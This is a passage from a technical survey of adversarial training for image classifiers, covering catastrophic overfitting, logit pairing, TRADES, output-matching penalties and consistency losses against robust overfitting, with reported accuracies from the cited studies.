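The 7.5% change may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns part of the target probability to wrong classes. With ten classes, this keeps the cross-entropy above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, while a uniform guess gives 2.3. If Pan measured the loss with this smoothing, a 7.5% change from 1.8 would cover about a sixth of the range between 1.4 and 2.3.

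The averaged weights stayed robust, at 44% to 46% under PGD-10, which is also less surprising than it sounds. Each batch multiplies the old average by 0.9995, so after a collapse lasting 75 batches, only about 4% of the average comes from those batches. If the weights follow a random walk, their average also drifts, with a lag, so averaging would not cancel random drift as Pan argues it does. The averaged weights eventually collapsed in 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs and in all 9 CIFAR-100 runs for which Pan could recover the data.

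The resets are better evidence, because they intervene in training. Pan's method replaces the weights with their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. For one random seed, the run with a reset finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack, but a threshold of ten points delayed the reset by an epoch and the run ended at 7.94%. With the same seed, resetting the weights at epoch 18 without any detector gave 49.99%, so the reset itself prevents the collapse, although its timing matters.

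Resets did not fix plain FGSM training. With no cap on resets, the method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in plain FGSM training that also shifts the average. This is a large concession, because a persistent bias means that training pushes the weights towards collapse rather than letting them drift there. The runs where resets worked used extra loss terms that match outputs on clean and adversarial images, and these terms are themselves smoothness penalties.

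Drift and lost linearity are also compatible. With the averaged weights, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions stayed at or above 0.75, so a reset both restores the old weights and makes FGSM useful again.

### Shortcuts and early layers

Perhaps the network learns an easier way to classify FGSM examples correctly than becoming robust to them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a label. On this account, FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and the network develops a separate pathway that responds to it.

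The main test added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class. In FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this raised final accuracy under PGD-50 from 0.00% to 21.00%. However, the published penalty depends on the weights only through the signs of gradients, which give gradient descent no signal, so the code presumably differs from the formula. Another difficulty is that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, although obvious class triggers should keep them apart. The proposed explanation is that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

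Two other interventions in the same work act on the weights. One epoch of training on clean images after a collapse made FGSM-RS training stable again in all three runs, though collapse tends to recur after such repairs. A penalty on unusually large weights prevented collapse in all three runs, but an ordinary $\ell_2$ weight penalty did not.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, also found a role for large weights. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured the change in the loss. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. When it began, the early layers became sensitive first, and they ended up the most distorted. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points, whereas removing small weights made almost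 no difference. The false robustness to FGSM therefore depends on the large weights. But removing them raised PGD accuracy only to 2.65%, so the network still had little genuine robustness.

Pan's measurements may be consistent with this. Eight convolutional layers in the later half of the network accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights, but the eight main convolutions there hold more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, so the change per weight may well have been larger in the early layers. Restoring the layers that changed most to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was not confined to a few layers.

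### What the remedies can prove

If the collapse is a feedback loop, a remedy can break it at any point. Noise and adaptive steps make the training examples more informative, weight penalties make a shortcut harder to learn, and a reset discards a shortcut that has started to form. Each of these remedies should leave the loss more linear, because a network that has not collapsed cannot have a large gap between FGSM and PGD. High gradient alignment after a successful remedy is therefore poor evidence that the remedy worked by restoring linearity.

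On PathMNIST, GradAlign failed at every weight that Teymourian and colleagues tried, and N-FGSM with its default settings reached 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 38.8% and 44.2% for weights from 1,000 to 20,000. So a linearity penalty can work where N-FGSM's noise fails, but the choice of linearity measure matters.

Even on CIFAR-10, the penalties don't always prevent collapse. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used it to prevent collapse at that budget. GradAlign's weight in those runs may have been too low. In the benchmark results Pan uses for comparison, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which suggests that at least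 one run collapsed.

The evidence that lost linearity is an early sign of catastrophic overfitting is stronger than the evidence that it is a cause. A direct test of causation would continue training several copies of a healthy checkpoint saved a few hundred batches before a known collapse. One copy would train briefly with a reward for low gradient alignment, then resume FGSM training without it. A control copy would have its weights moved equally far without lowering alignment. If lost linearity causes the collapse, the copy with low alignment should collapse early and the control should not.

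More copies could test the rival accounts. If a copy recovers when the trainer switches to PGD examples as soon as alignment starts to fall, lost linearity probably causes harm by weakening the training attack. Copies that differ only in the order of their training images would test the drift account, because their weights should move in different directions if the drift is random and in the same direction if the training loss is pushing them. Chance plays some part. Pan found that adding measurements during training, which altered the sequence of random numbers, changed which runs collapsed.

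To test whether a penalty is a sufficient safeguard, a trainer could use a strong search to track $e_{\max}$ in every penalised run, including those that collapse, alongside the penalty's own measure of nonlinearity. In a collapsed run, $e_{\max}$ must be large. If the penalty's measure has also risen, the penalty's weight was probably too low. If the measure has stayed low, the penalty is computed at the wrong points, and a higher weight is unlikely to help.

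## Matching outputs on clean and adversarial images

A penalty can also compare the network's outputs on a clean image $x$ with its outputs on an adversarial version $x + \delta$. LogitAlign compares two adversarial examples with each other, whereas the methods below push the adversarial outputs to match those at the clean image or, sometimes, at another reference point. These methods limit how far the outputs move, so they penalise steep slopes as well as curvature.

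### What the distance between outputs constrains

Let $\Delta z = z(x+\delta) - z(x)$ be the change in the logits, $p$ the predicted probabilities at $x$ and $q$ those at $x+\delta$. Most methods use either the squared distance between the logits or the KL divergence between the probabilities. For a small $\delta$ and a logit Jacobian $J$,

$$\|\Delta z\|_2^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

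The matrix $F$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix from the analysis of CURE. It weights the Jacobian by the predicted probabilities, so changes in the logits of unlikely classes barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the third logit rises by 1. The squared distance is 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.007. The squared distance also penalises equal shifts in all logits, which do not change the KL divergence.

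Both approximations contain $J\delta$ itself and not a change in $J$, which is why they penalise a steep plane. To compare them with CURE and GradAlign on the toy formulas, suppose that each formula gives the fall in the correct logit and that the other logits stay fixed:

| Toy formula | CURE penalty | GradAlign penalty | Squared change at the FGSM point | Squared change at the worst point | Largest rise in the box |
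|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 0.64 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 4 | 0.553 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

At the worst point, the squared change ranks the three formulas correctly. At the FGSM point, the twist again looks safest, so a single-step method that matches outputs still depends on the quality of its attack. The table is slightly unfair to CURE because the CURE column treats the formulas as losses. Even if the logits form a plane, the cross-entropy loss is curved, and CURE penalises that curvature unless the network is very confident.

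The KL divergence also has an exact link to LLR. If the logits are linear between $x$ and $x+\delta$, then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - g^\top\delta,$$

which is the linear-fit error that LLR penalises. In the earlier example, where a two-class margin falls from 2 to −1, both are 0.83. A KL penalty is therefore partly a linearity penalty, which may explain why TRADES lost so little accuracy when Qin and colleagues switched to a stronger attack.

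A network can lower the squared distance by shrinking all its logits, just as it can lower the Jacobian penalty, but this doesn't make it more robust. No perturbation can change the label if the correct logit leads by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\|$, and shrinking the logits reduces both the lead and $\|\Delta z\|$ by the same factor. The KL divergence responds to rescaling as the LLR error does, so it is better protected against this as long as the attack finds the worst point.

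### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added the squared logit distance to adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images:

$$\ell(x) + \ell(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2^2.$$

The reasoning behind adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was that labels show only that a clean image and its adversarial version belong to the same class, not that they are almost the same image. ALP gives the network that information. On ImageNet at 16/255, adding it to mixed adversarial training raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. Both figures were measured under targeted attacks of at most ten steps, which try to produce one particular wrong label.

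Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The loss around some images had become bumpier, so the attack needed more steps, but it succeeded almost as often as on an undefended network.

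Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The attacked model may also be a poor example of the method. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that this model fitted labels only on clean images, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

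Mosbach and colleagues also tested the mixture and two penalties from the original paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of randomly chosen pairs of clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Neither involves an attack, yet both had seemed to make networks robust. The default PGD attack below uses 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack uses more and larger steps, with 10,000 random starts per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

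| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, labels on clean images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Mixed adversarial training with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
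| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Full adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two low-compute penalties produced almost nothing but gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing was more accurate than every form of adversarial training under the default attack but less accurate than all of them under the strongest one. ALP did give some robustness. It added about three points to mixed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but did not help when every training image was adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it raised full adversarial training's accuracy under attack only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

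### How much of ALP is logit shrinkage?

A network can lower the ALP penalty simply by making its logits smaller. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* makes this explicit by writing each logit as a common scale $\gamma$ times a fixed value, which turns the pairing term for one logit into $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2(z - \tilde z)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is

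$$\gamma\,(z - \tilde z)^2,$$

so gradient descent on this term always pulls $\gamma$ towards zero unless the two logits already agree. The cross-entropy loss pulls the other way, because it needs differences between the logits to separate the classes.

In the same work's experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ALP cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain in robust accuracy, while adding it to ALP worsened the results. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from smaller logits rather than from matching pairs of images.

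However, that comparison used PGD-10, and small logits can make such an attack look weaker than it is. Label smoothing, which also shrinks the logits, gave a network more than 40% accuracy under PGD-10 without any adversarial training. Logit squeezing alone also looked effective in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments until they added attack steps and restarts. The paper on logit regularisation reports, though, that ALP kept its advantage on small datasets under attacks of up to 1,000 steps. It is unclear how much of the half that squeezing recovered is real robustness.

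### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also penalise the difference between clean and adversarial outputs, but their method, TRADES, has held up much better. Its usual form is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big].$$

TRADES fits labels only on clean images. Its attack does not use the label and searches for the perturbation that changes the outputs most, whereas ALP's attack maximises the classification loss. TRADES measures the change in outputs by KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero at the clean image. The gradient there is also zero, so the search must start from a slightly noisy copy.

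The search for an adversarial $\delta$ is essential, because penalising $J\delta$ does little good if the network hardly changes in the direction $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that matches outputs under random Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 was 0.15%.

The theory behind TRADES splits robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a single score whose sign gives the label, and let $\phi$ be a loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, such as the hinge loss $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that

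$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error, $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average loss on clean images, and a star marks the lowest achievable value. The function $\psi$ is non-decreasing and depends on the choice of $\phi$. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error because a perturbation that flips the label makes $f(x')f(x)$ negative, so the loss is at least 1. With the hinge loss, $\lambda = 1$ and $f(x) = 2$, an image contributes 2 if its score can fall to −0.5 and nothing if its score never falls below 1.5.

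Zhang and colleagues call the bound tight. When they trained a network to tell handwritten ones from threes with $\lambda = 2$, the measured robust error was 0.57% and the bound was 0.67 percentage points higher. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the bound is more than twice the measured error.

The multi-class method keeps the idea of the theorem but loses its guarantee. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$. For two classes, that cross-entropy is at least one bit whenever the labels differ, so it is still an upper bound on the boundary error. The KL form drops the entropy. Swapping probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 then flips the label but gives a penalty of only 0.0008. A small penalty therefore no longer implies a small boundary error, although the worst perturbation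 stays the same.

### The weight and the trade-off

The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. An artificial example in the paper shows why the two can conflict. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate on successive intervals of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that learns the pattern makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can move any point into an interval with the other label. A constant classifier is wrong on half the points, but no attack can increase its error. As $\beta$ grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the constant one.

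On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy on clean images and under PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031 (almost 8/255) was:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.4 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 3.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9, while going from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, probably because the task is much easier.

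The best-known TRADES network, a WideResNet trained with $\beta = 6$, had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.43% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack was 59.43%, higher than under any of the gradient-based attacks, so there is no sign of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with an older recipe, reached 44.04% under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used early stopping and a different architecture, reached 53.42% at almost the same perturbation budget. These results suggest that TRADES owes much of its lead over the older network to better training rather than to the penalty.

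### Masking when the weight is low

TRADES can nevertheless produce gradient masking at other settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$, changing only the random seed. A normal run had 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. An unstable run scored higher under PGD-10, at 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, so choosing between the two by PGD-10 accuracy would have selected the less robust network. The Square Attack alone reduced the unstable run's accuracy to 12.15%.

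Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under the Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| Weight $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
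| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. At $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the count from ten to zero. At $\beta = 1$, every run was unstable regardless of the learning rate. Instability was less common on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

The failure looks like catastrophic overfitting, although the training attack takes many steps. In some epochs the unstable network classified adversarial training images better than clean ones, much as FGSM accuracy exceeds clean accuracy after a collapse. The weight gradient of the KL term spiked in the epoch when the instability began, while the classification term's gradient stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that matching one set of outputs to another lets the network overfit to the particular perturbations that the TRADES attack produces. This alone doesn't explain why a smaller weight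 is more dangerous, which is possibly because a weak penalty leaves the network steeper and more curved, so the attack more often misses the worst point.

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, with a slight drop in clean training accuracy. Li and colleagues imitate this recovery by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever a measure of attack convergence rises above a threshold. For an adversarial example $x + \delta$ with input gradient $g$, the measure is

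$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} (\delta' - \delta)^\top g \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g,$$

the further rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts. It is zero if the attack has already reached the corner that its local gradient points to. A large value means that the attack has stopped at a point where the gradient still promises more.

### Single-step versions: GAT, NuAT and FGSM-PGI

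Several groups have used output matching in single-step training. Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), uses the squared distance between clean and adversarial outputs in both the attack and the training loss. In the attack, this term smooths the objective, so the first gradient is more likely to point in a useful direction. That should help most when the attack has only one step.

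NuAT replaces the squared distance with a nuclear norm over the whole batch. Let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the logit changes $\Delta z$ of the images in a batch. Its nuclear norm $\|D\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values, and for $B$ images and $K$ classes it satisfies

$$\|D\|_F \;\le\; \|D\|_* \;\le\; \sqrt{\min(B, K)}\;\|D\|_F.$$

With two images and two classes, the nuclear norm is 1.41 if the attack changes the logits of both images by $(1, 0)$, and 2 if it changes one by $(1, 0)$ and the other by $(0, 1)$. The summed squared distance is 2 in both cases. For a given summed squared distance, the nuclear norm is therefore lowest when all the changes point the same way. This contradicts Pan's description of it as penalising changes that concentrate in a few directions.

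FGSM-PGI starts its attack from a perturbation saved from earlier in training and penalises the distance between the outputs at that starting point and at the new adversarial example. This can leave a steep slope unpenalised. On the plane, the gradient never changes, so the saved perturbation may already be at the worst corner. The two points then coincide and the distance is zero, even though the outputs there are far from those on the clean image. Only the classification loss can then reduce the slope.

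Pan lists AutoAttack accuracies for all three at 8/255, taken from Pan and Yao's benchmark:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |

On CIFAR-10 they are within a point of one another, but NuAT and GAT fall well behind on the datasets with more classes. The inequality above suggests a reason for NuAT's drop. If the batch is large enough, the nuclear norm can be about 3 times the ordinary norm with ten classes and 10 times with a hundred, so a weight that suits CIFAR-10 may be far too strong for CIFAR-100.

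Pan's own experiments support this. The training loss behind the weight resets described earlier combines both kinds of penalty:

$$\ell(x) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|D\|_* + m\,\|\Delta z\|_2^2.$$

Like TRADES, it never fits a label to an adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, with $\gamma$ rising to 4 during training, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with resets. The same $\gamma$ gave 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, lowering $\gamma$ to 1.25 and raising $m$ to 4.5 gave 27.15%. The nuclear norm doesn't seem necessary on CIFAR-100, since three runs without it averaged 25.7%, against 26.1% for four runs with $\gamma = 1$ and $m = 2.5$.

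The penalties do not prevent catastrophic overfitting by themselves. The two CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed without resets ended with about 92% clean accuracy, 25% under 50-step PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated their robustness more than threefold.

### Which point should the adversarial outputs match?

Pan argues that the comparison has to include the clean image. The attack in these experiments randomly moves every colour value up or down by half the budget, giving $x + \delta_0$, and takes one step from there. A trainer could save a forward pass by comparing the adversarial outputs with those at $x + \delta_0$, which the attack has already computed. In Pan's view, this trains the network to flatten the gradient that the attack follows. The attack then weakens, the penalty falls, and the network can end up with masked gradients. The clean image does not depend on the current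 weights or on the attack.

On a linear function, the choice of reference point makes no difference on average. For the plane, the step from the starting point covers 0.05 or 0.1 along $x_1$, depending on the random sign, and ends 0.1 or 0.05 from the clean image, respectively. The mean squared change is 0.156 with either reference point. Any advantage of the clean image must therefore come from curvature, which a network can have between the starting point and the end of the step.

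Pan claims that using the starting point destroys robustness, but the results do not clearly support this. The one run listed for that setting scored 49.85% under AutoAttack, close to the full method's 50.45%. The failures occurred in related settings. Three runs without the clean outputs and with a higher penalty weight ended at 7.13%, 7.80% and 5.07%, even with resets. Another run, which used the averaged weights as its reference, collapsed early, reaching 94% accuracy on the training attack by epoch 8. The starting point therefore seems usable at a moderate weight. Masking at high weights is plausible, but Pan would need to vary the reference point and the weight separately to show that the reference point is the cause.

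### Matching high-confidence outputs

The clean image is a poor reference when the network misclassifies it. The identity that linked NoiseAug to LogitAlign also holds for a clean and an adversarial image:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + (p-y)^\top\Delta z.$$

The left-hand side is the loss in ordinary adversarial training, and TRADES leaves out the last term. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on a clean image and an attack reduces this to 0.01. The adversarial loss rises by 2.30, but the KL divergence is only 0.14. The TRADES attack may even raise the probability of the correct class on such an image. At a probability of 0.1, moving the margin by 1 towards the correct class produces a KL divergence of 0.059, compared with 0.035 for the same move away from it. The penalty then pulls the outputs back towards the wrong answer.

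One remedy is to match the adversarial outputs to the outputs on an image that the network classifies more confidently. UIAT (2023) creates this image, called an inverse adversarial example, by perturbing the clean image to lower its loss. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (ICCV 2025) found that the extra confidence comes partly from the background. As the inverse perturbation grew, a UIAT network's attention maps overlapped more with background regions.

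The paper's own method, DHAT, tries to remove the background's contribution. It uses an attention map to cut out the object, runs the network on what remains, and subtracts the resulting logits $\check z_B$ from the high-confidence logits $\check z$. With $\hat z$ for the logits on the adversarial example, the alignment penalty is

$$\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(\check z - \check z_B)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(\hat z)\big).$$

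A second term decreases as the component of $\check z$ perpendicular to $\check z_B$ gets longer. A network can also lower this term by scaling up its logits, which is the opposite of the incentive in ALP. DHAT adds both terms to an ordinary adversarial training loss, which, unlike the TRADES loss, fits labels on adversarial images.

With a WideResNet, a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets, the results were:

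| Dataset | UIAT: clean | UIAT: AutoAttack | DHAT: clean | DHAT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.94% | 52.17% | 83.95% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.65% | 29.03% | 59.14% | 30.17% |
| ImageNet | 62.64% | 40.18% | 65.90% | 41.70% |

DHAT improved both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, its lead over UIAT was twice as large under PGD-50 as under AutoAttack. In a CIFAR-10 ablation, UIAT alone reached 48.35% under AutoAttack. Subtracting the background raised this to 49.47%, adding the right-angle term instead raised it to 49.73%, and using both raised it to 50.25%. Better alignment targets therefore account for only part of the improvement.

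Subtracting the whole background can also remove useful information. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, the same group (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes but barely changed or even rose for others. Their method, HICAT, therefore subtracts a variable share of the background logits. A small predictor sets the share for each image, after learning from a separate classifier how much the background helps or hurts. They report more robustness than the matched baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. HICAT also takes its object masks from a pretrained robust network, so some of its advantage may come from these extra models rather than from how it matches outputs.

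## Consistency losses against robust overfitting

Multi-step training rarely suffers catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting still lowers its robust test accuracy late in the run. GradAlign does not prevent this slower decline. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch and keeping the most robust one avoids most of the damage. Evaluating a penalty therefore requires measuring robust test accuracy at both the best checkpoint and the last. A penalty that improves only the last checkpoint gives no more robustness than early stopping.

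### Two augmentations of one image

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, create two random augmentations of each training image, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$, and attack each one separately. The penalty compares the network's outputs on the two attacked images:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\ell\big(T_i(x)+\delta_i\big) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_1\,\|\,p_2), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}\big(z(T_i(x)+\delta_i)/\tau\big).$$

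JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $p_1$ and $p_2$ to their mean. Most experiments used $\lambda = 1$, and all the main ones used $\tau = 0.5$, which sharpens the probabilities before the comparison.

Tack and colleagues compare attacked images because an attack reveals which other class an image most resembles. In 77% of successful attacks, the network predicted the wrong class it had ranked highest on the clean image. Matching the outputs on the two augmentations without attacking them lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 55.18% to 53.11%, while matching the outputs on their attacked versions raised it to 56.38%.

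Like FGSM-PGI's penalty, this one can miss a steep slope, because the outputs agree whenever both attacks do the same damage.

Accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, after 200 epochs of PGD-10 training with and without the penalty, were:

| Dataset and network | PGD-10: best | PGD-10: last | With penalty: best | With penalty: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.63% | 40.43% | 49.05% | 48.57% |
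| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.24% | 45.62% | 54.08% | 52.36% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.38% | 19.85% | 25.52% | 24.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | 16.03% | 9.63% | 16.90% | 15.69% |

The penalty mainly prevents robust accuracy from falling after the best checkpoint. The last checkpoint gains 4.7 to 8.1 points, but the best gains only 0.1 to 2.8. On a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, the penalty raised the last checkpoint only from 46.32% to 47.68% and slightly lowered the best, from 49.32% to 49.01%.

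The table also gives the penalty too much credit. The baselines used only random crops and flips, whereas the networks with the penalty used AutoAugment, a much more varied set of image transformations. An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the two, with accuracy under PGD-100 at the last checkpoint:

| Training | PGD-100 |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 44.86% |
| With Cutout | 49.95% |
| With AutoAugment | 55.18% |
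| With AutoAugment and the penalty | 56.38% |

Augmentation accounts for about 10 of the 11.5 points. The remaining 1.2 points may not reflect a real gain in robustness, because PGD can overstate robustness here. When Tack and colleagues added a KL version of the penalty to TRADES, accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% under PGD-100 but fell from 46.32% to 43.25% under AutoAttack. That network's average confidence on clean images was only 0.37.

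### Agreement with an averaged copy of the network

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, compare the network's output on an adversarial example with the output of a second network on the clean image. The second network, called the teacher, has weights $\bar\theta$ that are a moving average of the first network's weights $\theta$:

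$$\ell(x+\delta;\theta) + \lambda\,\big\|p(x+\delta;\theta) - p(x;\bar\theta)\big\|_2^2, \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

The experiments used $\eta = 0.999$, with $\lambda = 30$ for a ResNet-18. The penalty begins at epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting usually starts. From then on, the attack maximises the whole expression.

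On CIFAR-10, averaged-model consistency raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.96% to 50.75% for a ResNet-18 and from 51.56% to 53.46% for a WideResNet. Tack and colleagues' penalty reached 49.16% on the ResNet-18 in the same comparison.

The evidence on the later fall is less direct, because Zhang, Gao and colleagues report the difference between training and test accuracy under PGD-10 at the last checkpoint but do not tabulate test accuracy itself. With the penalty, this difference shrank from 42.05 to 17.41 points on the ResNet-18. However, the difference also shrinks when a network fits its training images less well. Applying the penalty from the first epoch reduced it further, to 13.23 points, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.63% and clean accuracy from 83.56% to 79.46%.

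An ablation removed the averaging, so the network served as its own teacher. The difference between training and test accuracy hardly changed, and test robustness eventually reached a similar level. So the penalty reduces the overfitting, and averaging mainly speeds up the gain in robustness.

### Weighted logit differences (AdvLC)

*Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) traces robust overfitting to minimising the clean loss and to the rising curvature of the loss surface.

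For the first cause, they subtracted part of the clean loss during single-step training:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \alpha\,\ell(x).$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the gap between training and test adversarial loss shrank. This is only weak evidence that the clean loss causes robust overfitting, because at $\alpha = 1$ a network that gives the same output for every image already has zero loss, and it has no gap between training and test images that could grow. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they cannot explain why minimising the clean loss should cause robust overfitting.

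They make a better case for curvature. They measure the effectiveness of a training attack $\delta$ by comparing it with a PGD-50 attack $\delta^*$:

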